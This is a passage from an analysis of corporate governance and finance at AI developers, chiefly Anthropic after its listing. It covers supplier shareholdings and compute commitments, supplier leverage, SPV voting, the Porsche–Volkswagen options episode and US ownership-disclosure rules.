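Both companies' stakes in Anthropic are also capped. Google's cap is 14.99 per cent, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that court documents confirmed a contractual limit of about that size. Amazon's is 12 per cent, and the amended prospectus states that Amazon "has elected not to waive" it. This wording suggests that Amazon can lift the cap, in which case it protects Anthropic only while Amazon chooses to keep it. Press accounts of the filing do not explain how Amazon's stake of more than 14 per cent is compatible with a 12 per cent cap. The cap may apply only to certain shares, or Anthropic may calculate the percentage differently.

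Other suppliers became shareholders at the listing by buying the additional $26 billion of Class N stock, about 2.4 per cent of the company. The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners, all of which make chips or provide cloud computing, according to Anthropic (2026).

### Anthropic's computing contracts

Anthropic's largest obligations to these companies are payments for computing power. The table lists five commitments. The Amazon and SpaceXAI figures come from the prospectus, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The others come from a Wall Street Journal report on an earlier draft, which thezvi reproduces.

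| Supplier | Commitment | Other relationship |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn, into 2029 | Develops rival AI models |
| Google | $111bn | Owns 13.7% of Anthropic and develops rival AI models |
| Amazon | At least $110bn, May 2026 to April 2036 | Owns 14.7% of Anthropic and develops rival AI models |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86bn, to 2033 and 2034 | Smaller cloud companies |
| Microsoft | $31bn | Owns Anthropic stock and a large stake in OpenAI |

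Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments vary because they include different things. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 per cent of which it either could not cancel or would owe even if it did not use the capacity. MarketWatch estimated $807 billion in October, but according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, this figure combines firm commitments with possible spending. By the time of the listing, the prospectus showed more than $70 billion due within twelve months, more than $450 billion by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO: AI firm prices shares at $83*.

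Some suppliers also lend to Anthropic or finance it in stages. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom's notes cover Anthropic's chip rent, and the 9 per cent interest is added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the whole $42 billion at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) reports that Amazon has a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity and expires thirty months after the listing.

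### Whether suppliers have leverage

These contracts give suppliers leverage partly because Anthropic cannot easily reduce its payments, while Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. With payments of $70 billion a year, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers about $17.5 billion if its board stopped selling its main models for three months because they were unsafe. The directors would take that cost into account even if no supplier threatened them. Google's revenue targets could add to the pressure, since a long pause might also cost Anthropic funding.

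Suppliers have more leverage over Anthropic when it needs something new from them. An existing contract binds both sides, but a supplier can refuse to expand it or ask for something in return for postponing a payment. Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*), so it often needs more capacity. SpaceXAI is an especially awkward supplier because Elon Musk controls it and it competes directly with Anthropic.

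However, Anthropic buys from several competing companies, and the largest of the five commitments is about a quarter of their total. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and in May it said that Claude was the first leading model available on all three of the largest cloud platforms. If one supplier made unreasonable demands, Anthropic could give its next contract to another. Amazon and Google would also reduce the value of their own stakes, worth roughly $150 billion each at the offer price, if they harmed the company. OpenAI had no comparable choice in 2023, when Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider.

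Anthropic also has more money than the size of its commitments suggests. It had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it raised another $117.6 billion in November before fees. Together, these sums would cover more than three years of payments at $70 billion a year, leaving aside its other costs and what it has spent since June. Its annualised revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. But the payments will rise. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, so the company depends on continued growth.

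Anthropic's use of several suppliers is a persuasive argument against the fear that one of them will capture it, although Anthropic calls Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner", and a rival with no spare chips could not replace Amazon quickly. Competition among suppliers does much less to help a board resist pressure for growth, because Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI are each paid for providing more computing power, and none has an obvious financial reason to want Anthropic to slow down.

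Lenders to a developer's suppliers can matter too. One investment vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to capefearadvisors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that suppliers might delay, reduce or reprice capacity if such financing became scarce. This is mainly a financial risk, but a lender able to cut off funding would also have some bargaining power.

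### Who votes shares held through an SPV

Special-purpose vehicles (SPVs) let people invest in developers whose shares they could not buy directly. An SPV's manager uses the investors' money to buy shares in a funding round or from an employee. The manager usually decides how to vote the shares, unless the SPV's rules or an agreement with the developer provide otherwise.

Some SPVs invest in other SPVs. Suppose one vehicle holds 10 million shares in a developer, and a second vehicle buys 60 per cent of the first. The second vehicle's investors receive the returns on 6 million shares, minus two sets of fees. The first vehicle's manager casts all 10 million votes and may not know who those investors are. This separates voting power from financial interest much as the East India Company's nominees did, although here the investors know they are giving up the vote.

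Developers have tried to restrict investment through special purpose vehicles (SPVs). OpenAI warned in August 2025 that firms selling interests in SPVs might be evading its restrictions on transfers of its equity. It said it would not recognise such sales and that they would have no economic value for the buyer. Anthropic has said that a sale of its stock without its board's approval is void. The press reported in 2025 that Anthropic had asked Menlo Ventures, which had used an SPV to raise money for an earlier Anthropic round, to invest its own funds in the next one.

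A company can refuse to register an unapproved buyer of its shares, but a sale of interests in an SPV that holds its shares is harder to detect because the SPV remains the registered shareholder. The company can forbid these sales in its contract with the SPV, but it may learn of a breach only if somebody advertises the interests or complains. Anthropic's listing has reduced demand for these vehicles because anyone can now buy its Class A stock on the Nasdaq.

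It is well documented that investors hold developers' shares through SPVs and that one person can vote the shares of many vehicles. SpaceX's prospectus attributed the holdings of thirty funds and companies to one director. Somebody could secretly finance several apparently unrelated SPVs and direct all their votes, but there is no public evidence that anyone has done this at OpenAI or Anthropic.

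A concealed group of shareholders would also gain little at present, because ordinary shareholders cannot appoint OpenAI's directors or outvote Anthropic's founders. Such a group could affect a vote to remove an OpenAI director, or votes at Anthropic after the founders' share expires.

### Porsche's options on Volkswagen

Derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, can give investors economic exposure to a company even if they own none of its shares, directly or indirectly. In 2025 the brokerage Robinhood gave European customers derivatives in the form of tokens whose value depended on OpenAI's, and backed them with a stake in an SPV. OpenAI replied that the tokens were not equity and that it had not approved any transfer. Robinhood's customers had no prospect of influencing OpenAI, but a large derivative position can help an investor acquire control of a listed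 company.

On 26 October 2008, the carmaker Porsche announced that it owned 42.6 per cent of Volkswagen's ordinary shares and held cash-settled options on another 31.5 per cent. German law at the time did not require investors to disclose such options, so the market had not known how large Porsche's position was.

| Position in Volkswagen's ordinary shares, October 2008 | Share |
|---|---|
| Porsche, shares owned | 42.6% |
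| Porsche, cash-settled options | 31.5% |
| State of Lower Saxony | about 20.1% |
| Everyone else | about 5.8% |

A cash-settled option pays its holder the amount by which a share's price exceeds a set level. If the level is €100 and the share reaches €150, the bank that sold the option owes the holder €50. The bank usually protects itself by buying the share. When the option ends, the holder can put the €50 towards buying that share from the bank for €150. The bank has no duty to sell to the holder or to vote as the holder wishes, but it no longer needs the share, and the holder is an obvious buyer.

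Porsche's announcement caused a crisis for short sellers, who had borrowed Volkswagen shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. They needed to buy back roughly 12 or 13 per cent of the ordinary shares, but less than 6 per cent seemed to be available. The price rose from about €210 to more than €1,000 in two trading days, and Volkswagen was briefly the most valuable listed company in the world.

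Porsche wanted to reach 75 per cent of Volkswagen, which is normally enough under German law to take command of another company's management and finances. But a special statute required more than 80 per cent at Volkswagen, so Lower Saxony could block the plan with its fifth of the votes. The statute also capped each shareholder's votes at 20 per cent, but the European Court of Justice had ruled against the cap in 2007 and Germany was about to repeal it. Porsche ran short of money in 2009, and Volkswagen eventually bought its car business. The families behind Porsche still ended up with just over half of Volkswagen's votes through their holding company.

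A German court acquitted Porsche's former chief executive and finance chief of market manipulation in 2016. The case shows that an accurate share register can still be badly misleading about who is about to gain control. Since 2012 Germany has required investors to report large positions in cash-settled options. An investor could build a similar position in Anthropic's Class A stock now that it trades publicly, but could not outvote the founders even with all of those shares.

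### What American disclosure rules would reveal

Investors in listed American companies must report to the SEC when they become beneficial owners of more than 5 per cent of a class of voting stock. Investors who may want to influence control generally have five business days to file the long form, Schedule 13D, in which they disclose their identity, the source of their money, their intentions and any contracts they have concerning the shares. Passive investors can file a shorter form, and large institutions usually have more time to file.

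At Anthropic, 5 per cent of the Class A stock is about 370 million shares, worth roughly $31 billion at the offer price. Seven investors with 4.9 per cent each could own more than a third of the class without filing anything, provided that they acted independently. If they acted together to acquire, hold or dispose of the shares, the law would treat them as one person with 34.3 per cent. The SEC's rules also cover investors who act together to vote. As with the savings banks, the agreement need not be written, and the SEC said in 2023 that it need not be express, but regulators still need evidence that the investors co-ordinated.

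Amazon's and Google's holdings largely fall outside this rule because non-voting stock does not count. Anthropic named both companies in its prospectus anyway. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO: AMZN, GOOGL Take On Greater AI Risk-Reward* reports that they were the only large outside holders named, and that investors with less than 5 per cent who were not selling shares in the offering remained anonymous. The rule does not cover supply contracts either. Anthropic disclosed many of its supply contracts in the prospectus and exhibits but blacked out some figures, including one total for its computing commitments. OpenAI is not listed and has published no prospectus, so less is known about its contracts and shareholders.

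American law is less clear about positions like Porsche's. A cash-settled derivative does not normally make its holder a beneficial owner, because the holder has no right to vote or receive the shares. In 2008 a federal judge in New York found that a hedge fund, the Children's Investment Fund, had used swaps on shares in the railway company CSX to avoid reporting. He treated the fund as the owner of shares that banks had bought to protect themselves. The appeal court's judges disagreed about this in 2011 and left the question open. Under the SEC's 2023 guidance, such derivatives can make an investor a beneficial owner if they give the investor power over the shares or form part of a plan to evade the rule. An investor who already has to file Schedule 13D must also disclose any such derivatives.

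These reports would often identify the manager who votes an SPV's shares but not the people who supplied its money. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was supposed to help by requiring most small American companies to tell FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury, who owned at least 25 per cent of them or had substantial control. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they did not have to name American owners.

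The original rule would have revealed less about AI developers than its purpose suggests. The public could not have searched the register, many investment funds were exempt, and an investor who held a fifth of an SPV would usually have fallen below the threshold. But an investigator who suspected that one person controlled several vehicles could have started by comparing their entries. For SPVs formed in Delaware, the investigator must now have a reason to suspect the vehicles and then ask their managers or banks.
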